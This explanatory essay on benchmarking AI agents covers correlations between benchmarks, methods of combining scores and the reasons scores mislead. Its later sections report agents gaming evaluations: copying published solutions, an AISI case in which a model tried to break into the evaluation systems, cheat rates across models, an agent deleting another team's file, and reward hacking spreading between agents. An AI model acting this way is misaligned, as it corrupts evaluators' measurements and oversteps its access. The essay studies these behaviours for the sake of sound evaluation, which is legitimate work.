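APTBench also isn't evidence that different kinds of *agent* task require different abilities. Qin and colleagues found that a few models did well across the agent benchmarks. GLM-4.5, for example, was near the top in software repair, command-line work and customer service. They suggest that such models have a general ability to plan and respond to feedback, which one-step exam questions don't test. The results are therefore a reason to include agent tasks in an evaluation, but they give little guidance on how many kinds to include.

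#### Safety benchmarks

A general factor doesn't appear in every set of benchmarks. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared 18 models on tests of agent safety and found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks. When the analysis used ranks, parallel analysis retained no factors. Models that scored higher on two measures of capability tended to score lower on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents refuse harmful requests.

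Eighteen models is a small sample, but the result matters for tasks with written rules. An airline customer service agent has to be able to change a booking, and has to refuse when the policy forbids the change. Its skill at changing bookings probably improves with general capability, but its willingness to refuse may not.

### Is the factor a cause or a summary?

Krakauer distinguishes two meanings of general intelligence in psychology. One is a statistical summary of the tendency for people who do well on one test to do well on others. The other is a real mental capacity that causes this pattern, but the pattern alone doesn't show that such a capacity exists.

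The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the pattern can arise without a general ability. Suppose coding and conversation each draw on 60 small, unrelated skills of equal importance, and share 40 of them. The correlation between the two is then 40/60, or 0.67, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's figure for benchmarks in different categories. In this example, the correlation comes entirely from the shared skills.

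Language models also score alike because developers train them on much of the same internet text and know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at. If every company collects training data for coding, research and customer service at the same time, scores on all three will rise together even if progress on one doesn't improve the others.

Epoch AI describes these possibilities as a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives every score, and a "contingent" world, where developers have to pay for each improvement separately. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI sees the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialised training data as somewhat stronger evidence for it.

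An experiment would be more convincing than another analysis of finished models. Researchers could train copies of one model on a single kind of task, such as software repair, and measure whether their customer-service scores also rise. The scores should rise substantially if both tasks draw on a shared general ability, but barely move if models do well on both only because developers train them for both.

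The answer affects how far an evaluator can trust a prediction from one type of task to another. If scores correlate because the tasks draw on a shared ability, a high coding score is a good reason to expect competence in conversation. If they correlate only because developers work on both skills, that prediction fails for a model whose developer neglects conversational tasks such as customer service.

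### Agents that rank alike but can't do the job

Suppose the general factor were perfect. Would an evaluator still need a mixed set? Consider three agents with these success rates.

| Agent | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| F | 50% | 2% |
| G | 70% | 4% |
| H | 90% | 6% |

The correlation is exactly 1 and the first component accounts for all of the variance, yet none of the agents can hold a useful conversation. A researcher who saw only those two statistics might wrongly conclude that one benchmark is enough. A company that chose Agent H for customer service because of its coding score would disappoint 94 out of 100 customers.

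The statistics don't show this because standardising removes each column's average, so 2%, 4% and 6% become identical to 50%, 70% and 90%. Correlations and components describe how agents differ from one another but don't show whether any of them is good enough.

The scores in the table fit a simple formula, in which the conversation score is a tenth of the coding score minus three points. An evaluator could use it to predict a new agent's conversation score without running the conversation test. But someone has to run both tests on several agents to find the formula, and check occasionally that it still holds.

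A low correlation between two benchmarks can mislead too. If ten agents all complete between 95% and 97% of the tasks on both, chance may decide their order and the correlation may be close to zero, even though all ten can do both kinds of task.

Scores from real models show a strong general factor, but also surprising weaknesses. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) found a single general factor across 156 models and ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models simple tests from clinical psychology. In one, the player looks for tokens hidden in boxes and should avoid opening boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as an image, and 0.99 when it also received a text description. Across the ten models, scores on the image versions ranged from 0 to 1, while nearly all of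 the 11 human participants scored close to 1.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos similarly warn that their method's ability to predict a benchmark's scores does not make the benchmark unnecessary, because running it can still show where a model fails. An evaluator who only wants to rank many similar agents cheaply can reasonably drop benchmarks that correlate strongly with others, but finding out whether an agent can do four kinds of work requires testing all four.

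This applies especially to agents, because a harness can prevent a model from using an ability it has. A formula based on a model's scores in a chat harness would wrongly predict that the same model can help telecom customers in a coding harness that has no way to message them.

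## How should scores on unlike tasks be combined?

An evaluator who has tested agents on all four kinds of task usually wants to rank the agents, and the ranking can depend on how the evaluator combines the scores. The following scores for two agents are invented.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | 90 | 60 |
| Conversation under rules | 20 | 58 |
| Research | 60 | 60 |
| Many possible actions | 70 | 58 |
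| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 59 |
| Geometric mean | 52 | 59 |
| Lowest score | 20 | 58 |

Agent A scores higher on the arithmetic mean, and Agent B scores higher on the other two summaries. The arithmetic mean is the share of tasks an agent would complete if it were given equal numbers of each kind. Out of 100 such tasks, A would complete 60 and B 59. The lowest score shows how well an agent does on its worst kind of task.

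The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores. If a project requires success on one task of each kind, and the successes are independent, the product is the share of projects an agent would finish. A would finish $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.7$, or 7.6%, and B would finish 12.1%.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats these summaries as members of one family,

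$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

The arithmetic mean has $p = 1$, the geometric mean is the limit as $p$ approaches 0, and the lowest score is the limit as $p$ goes to minus infinity. The lower $p$ is, the less an agent's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. Agent A leads only when $p$ is above about 0.85, so even a mild penalty for unevenness puts B ahead. The paper recommends looking at how the combined score changes over a range of $p$. B's score stays nearly constant, while A's falls from 60 at $p = 1$ to 43 at $p = -1$.

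The geometric mean also handles differences in benchmark difficulty better. If harder conversation tasks halved every agent's score on that benchmark, all the geometric means would shrink by the same factor, so the ranking would not change. But A's lead on the arithmetic mean would grow from 1 point to almost 6, because B scored higher on conversation and would lose more points.

A single score of zero makes the whole geometric mean zero. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which ranks organisations by how efficiently they use AI, avoids this by replacing very low values with one billionth. The choice of replacement can greatly change the mean. An agent with three scores of 90% and one of zero would get a geometric mean of 0.5% with that replacement, and 29% if the replacement were one hundredth. An agent that fails all 20 tasks in a small sample may still have a true success rate of several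 per cent, so its score of zero isn't evidence for the lower replacement over the higher one.

*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) raises three questions about any total score read as a measure of general capability. The first is whether a point means the same thing on each benchmark, which rescaling all scores to 0–1 doesn't guarantee. The second is whether the total supports the broader conclusion people draw from it. The third is whether success on one benchmark may make up for failure on another. In legal research, the paper argues, skill with numbers does not make up for citing a source that nobody can find. Whether such a trade-off is acceptable depends on how people will use the agent, so no formula can settle it.

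### Hidden weights

Even in a plain average, the choice of benchmarks determines how much each kind of task counts. Three of the six benchmarks on the Open Agent Leaderboard are customer service tests from TauBench, and the leaderboard's software, Exgentic, treats them as domains of a single benchmark called "tau2". A plain average of all six would give customer service 50% of the weight and coding, research and AppWorld 16.7% each. Weighting each kind of task equally would give each one 25%.

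This can change which agent ranks first. Suppose Agents A and B get their conversation scores on all three TauBench domains. A's mean over the six benchmarks is then $(90 + 60 + 70 + 3 \times 20)/6$, or 46.7, and B's is 58.7, so B leads by 12 points instead of trailing by one.

The effect on real agents is probably smaller. Wang's rough estimates for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 average 72.8% over the six benchmarks and 68.9% over the four kinds of task. That difference of about four points is still larger than the one-point gap between second and third place on the leaderboard. An evaluator could defend giving customer service half the weight, for example because many companies want agents for it, but should then state that reason next to the ranking.

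Missing scores can also change the weights. OpenHands (2026) publishes an index of models running in its coding harness, with categories based on SWE-bench, three other software benchmarks and GAIA. Software therefore has 80% of the weight when a model completes all five. The index averages only the benchmarks a model has completed, so omitting a hard one could raise the model's average. OpenHands does show how many each model completed, and the leading entries completed all five.

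If agents score between 88% and 92% on retail conversations and between 20% and 80% on AppWorld, AppWorld will almost entirely determine their ranking by average score because its scores are more spread out. Standardising the scores gives both benchmarks the same spread, but it also magnifies the four-point range in the retail scores, which may be mostly due to luck.

### Benchmarks as voters

One way to avoid comparing points across benchmarks is to use only the order of the agents on each one. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election, with benchmarks as voters and models as candidates. Its example starts with nine benchmarks and three models, called P, Q and R here, and then adds a fourth model, S.

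| Number of benchmarks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

A common method ranks models by how often each beats another on a benchmark. Under this method, adding a model can change how the others rank, even if their own scores stay the same. Suppose models P, Q and R are compared on nine benchmarks, and P and Q tie with 10 wins each while R has 7. A fourth model, S, is then added. It loses to Q on all nine benchmarks but to P on only six, so Q now leads P by 19 wins to 16.

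The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of combining rankings has some flaw of this sort. Applied to benchmarks, Arrow's theorem shows that no method can meet all of these conditions when there are three or more models:

- No single benchmark always decides the overall order.
- If one model beats another on every benchmark, it also ranks higher overall.
- The order of two models depends only on how the benchmarks order those two.
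- The method produces a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of benchmark rankings.

Counting wins breaks the third condition, but averaging raw scores doesn't, because a model's average stays the same when another model is added. The theorem doesn't cover such averages, since they use more information than the models' order on each benchmark. But averaging again assumes that a point on one benchmark is worth the same as a point on another. If the scores are standardised first, a model's average no longer stays the same, because each new model changes the benchmarks' means and spreads.

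#### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt then measured how far such changes could reorder 18 existing collections of tasks in language, code and images, none of which tested agents. For the 11 collections that combine rankings, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models that would change the order most if added. In more than half of these collections, some model could move by at least half the length of the ranking. That move can be small, because seven of the collections cover only 26 models each. The top fifth is then about five models, and half the length is two places.

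Researchers took seven benchmarks that average scores across tasks and simulated replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This moves every model's score on the task toward chance without changing the models' order, so it works like giving the task less weight in the average. On GLUE, whose language tasks mostly rank models alike, the most disruptive choice of replacements reversed the order of 11% of pairs of models. On OpenLLM, which mixes mathematics, science and common sense, it reversed 54%. Across the seven benchmarks, the share of pairs that could be reversed had a correlation of 0.96 with how much the tasks disagreed in ranking models.

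Zhang and Hardt conclude that more diverse collections are less stable. But their term "irrelevant changes" is too strong for the collections that average task scores. The experiment could reduce a task's weight to 1% or less, which practically removes the task, and removing a task that measures something different *should* sometimes change the ranking. A milder version of the experiment is more troubling. It kept at least half of every task's answers, so no task had more than twice the weight of another, yet it could still reverse the order of 13% of model pairs on OpenLLM and move one model by 45% of the ranking's length. TauBench's three-to-one weight on the Open Agent Leaderboard is a larger imbalance.

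Hardy and colleagues found that spreading tasks over more benchmarks makes a ranking more reliable. They estimated the average effect with sensible weights, while Zhang and Hardt looked for the worst case. The two findings are compatible, because a varied set of benchmarks can give a better ranking on average and still be easier to manipulate through the choice of weights.

#### When the impossibility disappears

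Arrow's last condition requires a method to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real benchmarks may produce only some of them. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) therefore look for cases where a simple majority vote works. In such a vote, one model beats another if more voters prefer it.

The nine benchmarks above show how such a vote can fail. P beats Q by six to three, Q beats R by seven to two, and R beats P by five to four, so the results go in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues describe three patterns that rule out these circles and let majority voting meet Arrow's other conditions:

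- *Single-peaked rankings:* the models can stand in a line so that each voter has one favourite and likes models less the further they are from it on either side.
- *Group-separable rankings:* any set of three or more models contains a smaller group that each voter places either entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- *Near-consensus:* any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

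The guarantee for the first two patterns requires an odd number of voters. In most of the experiments, the voters are different measures of performance on the same exam subject. On questions about human aging, for example, one version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and another version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The three rankings are single-peaked, with the version that gave the shortest answers in the middle of the line. That version beats each of the others by two votes to one.

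Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on 57 exam subjects. At least one pattern held on every subject in 46.5% of the combinations. When each subject was counted separately, majority voting produced a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The result depends heavily on the measures. Three near-identical measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, while one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency did so 81% of the time.

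The reply shows that Arrow's theorem doesn't undermine every benchmark ranking, but that is less reassuring for mixed sets. The three patterns are more common when the voters agree, and evaluators combine unlike tasks partly because they expect disagreement. Four kinds of task are also an even number of voters. Because model scores share a strong general factor, agents of very different strength will probably rank in the same order on most benchmarks. Circular rankings are therefore most likely among closely matched leaders, which are often the agents whose order people care about most.

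If there is no consistent ranking, the paper suggests checking whether one model still beats every other. If none does, it suggests reporting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside it. On 80 machine-learning data sets from OpenML, a public repository, majority voting gave a full ranking on 40, a single winner on another 21 and a shortlist on 18 more.

### Eight voting rules

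An evaluator who wants to use votes still has to choose a voting rule. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight. The last column of this table shows the result of applying each rule to P, Q and R.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Counts first places | P |
| Borda | Gives equal steps in points from last place to first | P and Q tie |
| Dowdall | Gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third | P |
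| Threshold | Picks the model with the fewest last places | Q |
| Baldwin | Repeatedly removes the model with the lowest Borda score | P |
| Condorcet | Requires a model to beat every other by majority | None |
| Copeland | Subtracts majority defeats from majority wins | All three tie |
| Minimax | Picks the model whose worst majority defeat is the smallest | P |

Plurality favors agents that are the best at something, which suits someone who will pick a different agent for each job. Someone who needs a single agent to do everything wants something closer to the Threshold rule, which favors agents that avoid very poor results.

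Rofin and colleagues used several voting rules to rerank 30 entries on GLUE, including a human baseline. The human baseline moved up by as many as 13 places, depending on the rule, and came second under Plurality because people were best at several tasks. The researchers also added the entries one at a time and counted how often a new entry changed the order of the earlier ones. This happened about nine times with Dowdall, eight with Borda and three with Copeland or Minimax, but never with the arithmetic mean. Minimax was more stable than Borda partly because it left many of the entries tied.

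All these rules ignore the size of a win. In the opening example, Agent A beats B on code and on tasks with many possible actions, loses on conversation and ties on research. It therefore wins a majority vote by two to one, despite completing only 20% of conversations. If each TauBench domain had its own vote, B would win by three to two. *Vote'n'Rank* offers two remedies for this duplication. An evaluator can give each TauBench domain a third of a vote, or combine the three domains into one ranking and then count that ranking as one vote.

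### A fitted ability scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) handles differences in difficulty by estimating them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which gives each model $m$ one capability, $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

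A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 4, models with capabilities of 2, 2.5 and 3 should score 50%, 88% and 98%. Going from 88% to 98% therefore represents as large an improvement in capability as going from 50% to 88%, which is reasonable because a nearly saturated benchmark has little room left to show progress.

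Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, using 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, fewer than a fifth of the possible scores. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. In a plain average, a model could gain an automatic advantage by skipping hard benchmarks, but this method removes that advantage. The raw scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

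The fit gives the benchmarks unequal weights. A small error in a score changes the estimated capability in proportion to the slope of the curve at that point, $\alpha_b\, s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the predicted score. If two benchmarks have the same $\alpha_b$, one where the model scores 50% has about five times as much influence as one where it scores 95%.

The index does not penalise unevenness. If all four benchmarks had the same difficulty and slope, the best-fitting capability would depend only on the arithmetic mean, and Agent A would rank above B again. A's score of 20% in conversation would show up only as a large gap between the predicted and actual scores.

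Ho and colleagues chose a single number for simplicity, and they say it can't really capture a model's abilities. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions made using that number explained an average of 81% of the variation. Some of the errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very good in its own field, and it publishes separate indices for areas such as mathematics and software engineering.

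The data also complicate comparisons between agents, because many of the scores come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, and the equation has no term for the harness. Evaluators could estimate a separate capability for each combination of model and harness, but they would need results for each combination on several benchmarks. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmarks per model.

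### Weights set in advance

Artificial Analysis instead chooses its weights and publishes them. Version 5.0 of its Intelligence Index has four categories worth 25% each.

| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 (hard subset) 10% |
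| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

In AA-Briefcase, models produce files for 91 office tasks, and in GDP.pdf they answer questions about long documents. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 factual questions and makes up 15 percentage points of the combined score. Ten of those points are for correct answers and five are for a low hallucination rate, so a model that answers wrongly when it should decline to answer loses points on both measures.

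Anyone can work out how a change in one score affects the total. A ten-point gain on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, and the same gain on AutomationBench adds 0.5. But weighting the categories equally doesn't give each skill equal weight. Terminal-Bench-Science counts as science, but models do its tasks through a command line. It and the coding category together make up at least 40% of the index, so at least that share depends on code or a terminal. None of the nine evaluations involves a conversation with a customer.

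A model gets no credit for an AutomationBench task if it breaks a guardrail, but even if it did so on every task in that benchmark, its total index score would fall by at most five points. A company that needs an agent to obey written rules should look at the AutomationBench score separately.

The scores also come in different units. Most are success rates, but AA-Briefcase uses Elo ratings, which come from pairwise comparisons between models. A model's rating can depend on which other models it is compared with, a weakness that also affects win counts. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style benchmarks out of the ECI because its method requires scores between 0 and 1.

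### Profiles, minimums and costs

A profile reports the score on each kind of task and leaves the weighting to the reader. In the opening example, suppose a share $w$ of a company's work is conversation and the rest is split equally among the other three kinds. A would complete $(73.3 - 53.3w)$% of the tasks and B would complete $(59.3 - 1.3w)$%, so A is the better choice only if conversation makes up less than about 27% of the work. The company could not work this out from the two agents' averages alone.

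If one agent scores higher than another on every benchmark, it ranks higher by any mean with positive weights, by lowest score and by majority vote across benchmarks. Evaluators don't need to choose weights to rank those two agents. If each agent scores higher on some benchmarks, the ranking reflects someone's priorities, so an evaluator who publishes a total should also publish the score on each benchmark.

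The minimum score is useful when any serious weakness would rule an agent out, but it may reflect the difficulty of the hardest benchmark rather than a weakness in the agent. Chance also tends to push it below the agent's true lowest success rate. If an agent's true success rate is 60% on each of four benchmarks, and each measured score has a standard error of five points, the lowest of the four will average about 55%.

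Separate pass marks often work better, because an evaluator can set a lower one for a harder benchmark. Rofin and colleagues include a related measure that adds up how far a system falls short of a target. With a target of 50% on every kind of task, Agent A falls 30 points short on conversation and B doesn't fall short at all. Raising A's score from 70% to 90% on tasks with many possible actions wouldn't improve its result. This measure suits a company that needs acceptable performance on every kind of task, but not one that would benefit from every extra success.

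Cost is hard to include in any of these totals because someone would have to decide how many dollars a percentage point is worth. Exgentic's *Open Agent Leaderboard* page instead shows a *Pareto frontier* of success and cost. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also marks this frontier. On its page for the harness *HF Open Deep Research*, a GPT-5 run that scored 62.8% on GAIA for about $360 is off the frontier, so another agent had a better combination of accuracy and cost.

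In the rounded figures for the Open Agent Leaderboard's top five, only ReAct with shortlisting, running Opus 4.5, is off the frontier of cost and success rate. The same harness with Gemini 3 Pro has the same 62% success rate at about a sixth of the cost. Claude Code costs nearly twice as much as Smolagent and is on the frontier only because it scored one point higher, so it would drop off if that point were due to luck.

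An agent can be on the frontier and still be a poor buy. Smolagent succeeds on 66% of tasks at $4.39 each. A company could instead send a random 36% of its tasks to OpenAI Solo, which succeeds on 73% at $8.54 each, and the rest to the Gemini agent at $0.66. It would also complete about 66% of the tasks, but at an average of $3.50 each. It might do better still by using the profiles to decide which agent gets each task. The frontier can't be used for this because it measures success as an average over six benchmarks, half of them from TauBench.

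## When does a good score not come from the ability being tested?

Combining misleading scores cannot fix them, whatever the method. An agent that passes a SWE-bench task may have worked out the fix, remembered it from training or found it published, and the grader gives it the same credit in each case. An agent that fails may lack the ability, or the test may be broken. Misleading scores have four main causes.

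| Cause | Usual effect on scores | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answers seen in training (contamination) | Raises them | A model recalls the human fix for a SWE-bench issue |
| Shortcuts during the run | Raises them | An agent looks up a solution it was supposed to work out |
| Faulty tasks or graders | Either | Tests demand a function name that the issue never mentions, or let a bad patch through |
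| Harness errors | Usually lowers them | The agent's browser crashes |

Contamination and shortcuts both give an agent an answer it did not work out, but they need different remedies. New tasks remove contamination, at least for a while, but they may do nothing about shortcuts, because an agent can often find the new answers in the same place as the old ones.

Whether an action is a shortcut depends on what the benchmark is for. Searching the web for an answer is what BrowseComp tests, but it defeats the purpose of a test of scientific reasoning. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore ask whether earning the score requires the intended ability, not whether the agent broke a rule. They call this requirement *protocol validity*.

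### An audit of 2,385 runs

Shao and colleagues look for evidence of shortcuts in the log of a run, which records the agent's messages, actions and results. The log must show that the benchmark left a shortcut open, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. A program picks out suspicious passages, the model GPT-5.5 judges each one, and further checks confirm that the evidence it cites is in the log.

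An empty submission that gets full marks counts as a case of this because the score is wrong, even though the agent did nothing clever. Opening a hidden file doesn't count if the agent makes no use of it.

The audit covered 15 benchmarks. These are some of the results.

| Benchmark | Runs audited | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Science (research problems) | 494, all passing | 67.0% |
| AutoLab | 36 | 66.7% |
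| SWE-bench Verified | 106, chosen as suspicious | 21.7% |
| Terminal-Bench | 52, chosen as suspicious | 7.7% |
| An in-house BrowseComp variant | 300 | 1.0% |
| An in-house software benchmark (Hy-SWE Max) | 300 | 0% |

Across all 15 benchmarks, 431 of the 2,385 runs (18%) were misleading, but 331 of those came from Frontier Science, and without it the figure is 5%. So an evaluator can't correct every benchmark by subtracting one typical rate. For SWE-bench, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so its figure doesn't estimate the rate for the whole benchmark. The audit did not include AppWorld or the TauBench family.

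On Frontier Science, the agents had mostly found the paper a problem came from and copied its solution. GPT-5.5 passed 283 of 480 attempts (59%) and Kimi K2.6 passed 211 of 480 (44%). Without the misleading passes, their scores drop to about 21% and 13%, and GPT-5.5's lead shrinks from 15 points to 7. The true scores are probably between the two sets of figures, because the agents could have solved some of those problems without the paper.

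Shao and colleagues also measured score inflation,

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

which is the score with the shortcut minus the score without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. They had a suitable comparison in only five cases, where $G$ ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The largest gap came from the empty submission. The smallest came from Frontier Science, where answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others averaged 0.403. Of the other three cases, two came from another benchmark's developers and one was a demonstration that the researchers built themselves. The range therefore shows how much a shortcut can be worth when it works, but it is no guide to how inflated an ordinary benchmark score is.

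The audit probably misses some shortcuts. In a sample of 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science runs, it caught 29 of the 38 that copied a solution and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones. In the other three runs, the model answered from memory without using any tools. The audit flagged none of these because a remembered answer leaves no trace in the log, so its figures don't measure contamination.

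### Broken tasks and graders

Shi and colleagues built Harbor-Index from the 6,627 tasks in their large evaluation. They first kept the 1,311 that three leading models solved in at most a third of 18 attempts. A model then screened these for faults such as tests that don't match the instructions, which left 307 for human reviewers.

The reviewers still rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In a task from CRustBench, for example, the agent has to translate a program into Rust. The tests require one particular hand-written interface, so correct translations that organise the code differently fail. After further repairs and removals, 82 tasks remained.

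A search for hard tasks also picks out broken ones, so this finding doesn't show that a third of all benchmark tasks are broken. Within a single benchmark, broken tasks make up a growing share of the failures as agents improve. Suppose 5 of its 100 tasks are impossible. When the best agent solves 50, the impossible tasks make up a tenth of its failures. When it solves 90, they make up half, and agents can solve at most 5 more tasks.

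Impossible tasks also favour agents that cheat, because an honest agent has to fail them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. If an evaluator collects hard tasks without checking that each one has a solution, the highest-scoring agents may be the ones most willing to cheat.

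Graders can also be too lenient, and more so for some agents than for others. Dong and colleagues found that stronger tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of the passing patches from each of the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. After this correction, the number of agents statistically tied for first place fell from 23 to five. An audit they cite found the opposite error on OSWorld, a test of computer use, where about one in six failed runs should have passed.

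Faulty tasks most distort measures that require repeated success. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found that errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks had led to leading agents' $\text{pass}^5$, the chance of succeeding on all five attempts, being understated by nearly 50%.

When GPT-4.1 played the customer in τ²-bench, its mistakes made the task impossible in 13% of airline conversations. If those mistakes occur at random, a perfect agent would succeed 87% of the time on one attempt, but only $0.87^5$, or 50%, of the time on five attempts in a row.

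### Harness errors

Harness errors usually lower scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL) used a model to search 1,634 logs from three benchmarks. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or a code library that wouldn't load. The obstacle didn't necessarily cause the failure, since agents often recover from errors, but some of these failures must reflect the setup more than the agent's ability.

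Time limits also affect scores. On Harbor-Index, agents ran out of time in 42% of attempts with the general-purpose harness Terminus-2 and in 26% when the same models ran in Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI. GPT-5.5 passed 19.5% of the tasks in Terminus-2 and 28.0% in Codex. Terminus-2 also has no built-in tools for images or the web, so timeouts probably explain only part of that gap.

A harness can also inflate scores. HAL discarded a τ-bench harness because its prompts contained examples from the benchmark. The harness came from the benchmark's official code, and the HAL team discovered the leak only after paying for the runs.

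### How often different agents cheat

Some agents take shortcuts more often than others, which may distort rankings. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published the results of a test that it ran several times on each of 20 models, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures for more of the models.

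| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences here mean little because the uncertainty is large. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than fooling a grader. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. That is alarming in a product, but it wouldn't necessarily raise a benchmark score.

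To see what such differences could do to a comparison, let $a$ be the share of tasks an agent can pass honestly, $e$ the share of the remaining tasks that have a working shortcut, and $c$ the chance that the agent takes it. Its score is then

$$a + (1-a)\,e\,c.$$

Suppose a fifth of the tasks an agent can't solve have a working shortcut. Two agents can each solve 60% of the tasks honestly, and they cheat at Gray Swan's rates for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first would score 60.1% and the second 65.0%. Even if the second could solve only 56% honestly, it would still rank first, with 61.5%. The example assumes that these rates carry over to other benchmarks, which they may not, but gaps of a few points decide many places on agent leaderboards.

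The formula also shows that weaker agents gain more from the same tendency to take shortcuts, because they have more failures that shortcuts can turn into passes. Shortcuts can therefore make the gap in scores between a weak agent and a strong one smaller than the gap in ability.

### What mixing can and can't remove

Averaging over several benchmarks greatly reduces the effect of a fault in only one of them. If a bad grader adds 12 points to an agent's score on one of six equally weighted benchmarks, the average rises by two points. If all six scores have unrelated errors, each with a standard deviation of six points, the standard deviation of the average is $6/\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4 points.

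The effect of a habit of taking shortcuts doesn't shrink in this way. In the example above, the second agent could solve 60% of the tasks honestly, and cheating added five points to its score. If all six benchmarks offer the same opportunities to cheat, cheating adds five points to each score and therefore to the average. Adding a seventh benchmark of the same sort would make the ranking more reliable, in the sense that the same agent would keep coming first, but the ranking would still partly reflect willingness to cheat.

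There is decent evidence that the habit of cheating appears across tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 62.8% over Gray Swan's 25 scenarios, which it could only do by cheating in at least 16 of them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. The agents then got a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, and 70% of those that had seen a successful cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. Most evaluators start each task with a blank memory, so this carry-over matters mainly for agents that remember earlier tasks, though the 32% cheated without any example to follow.

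Every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time on its cybersecurity tasks, and the rate had no clear relation to how capable the model was. Evaluators therefore can't adjust for cheating by assuming that it rises or falls with ability. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* lists rates from 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each. These rates are for attempts, and AISI reviews its runs by hand so that successful cheats don't count toward scores. The rates also vary far less between models than Gray Swan's do, so the distortion may be small among some groups of models and large among others.

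A mixed set of benchmarks can vary the opportunities for shortcuts. An agent on BrowseComp-Plus searches a fixed collection of documents, so it can't stumble on the benchmark's answers online. In a TauBench conversation, it has about a dozen tools and no web access, unless an adapter gives it more. If an agent does well only where shortcuts are available, that pattern may be visible in its scores on the separate benchmarks but not in their average. The pattern wouldn't prove that the agent took shortcuts, though, because an agent that is better at software than at customer service would produce the same one.

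### Reading the logs

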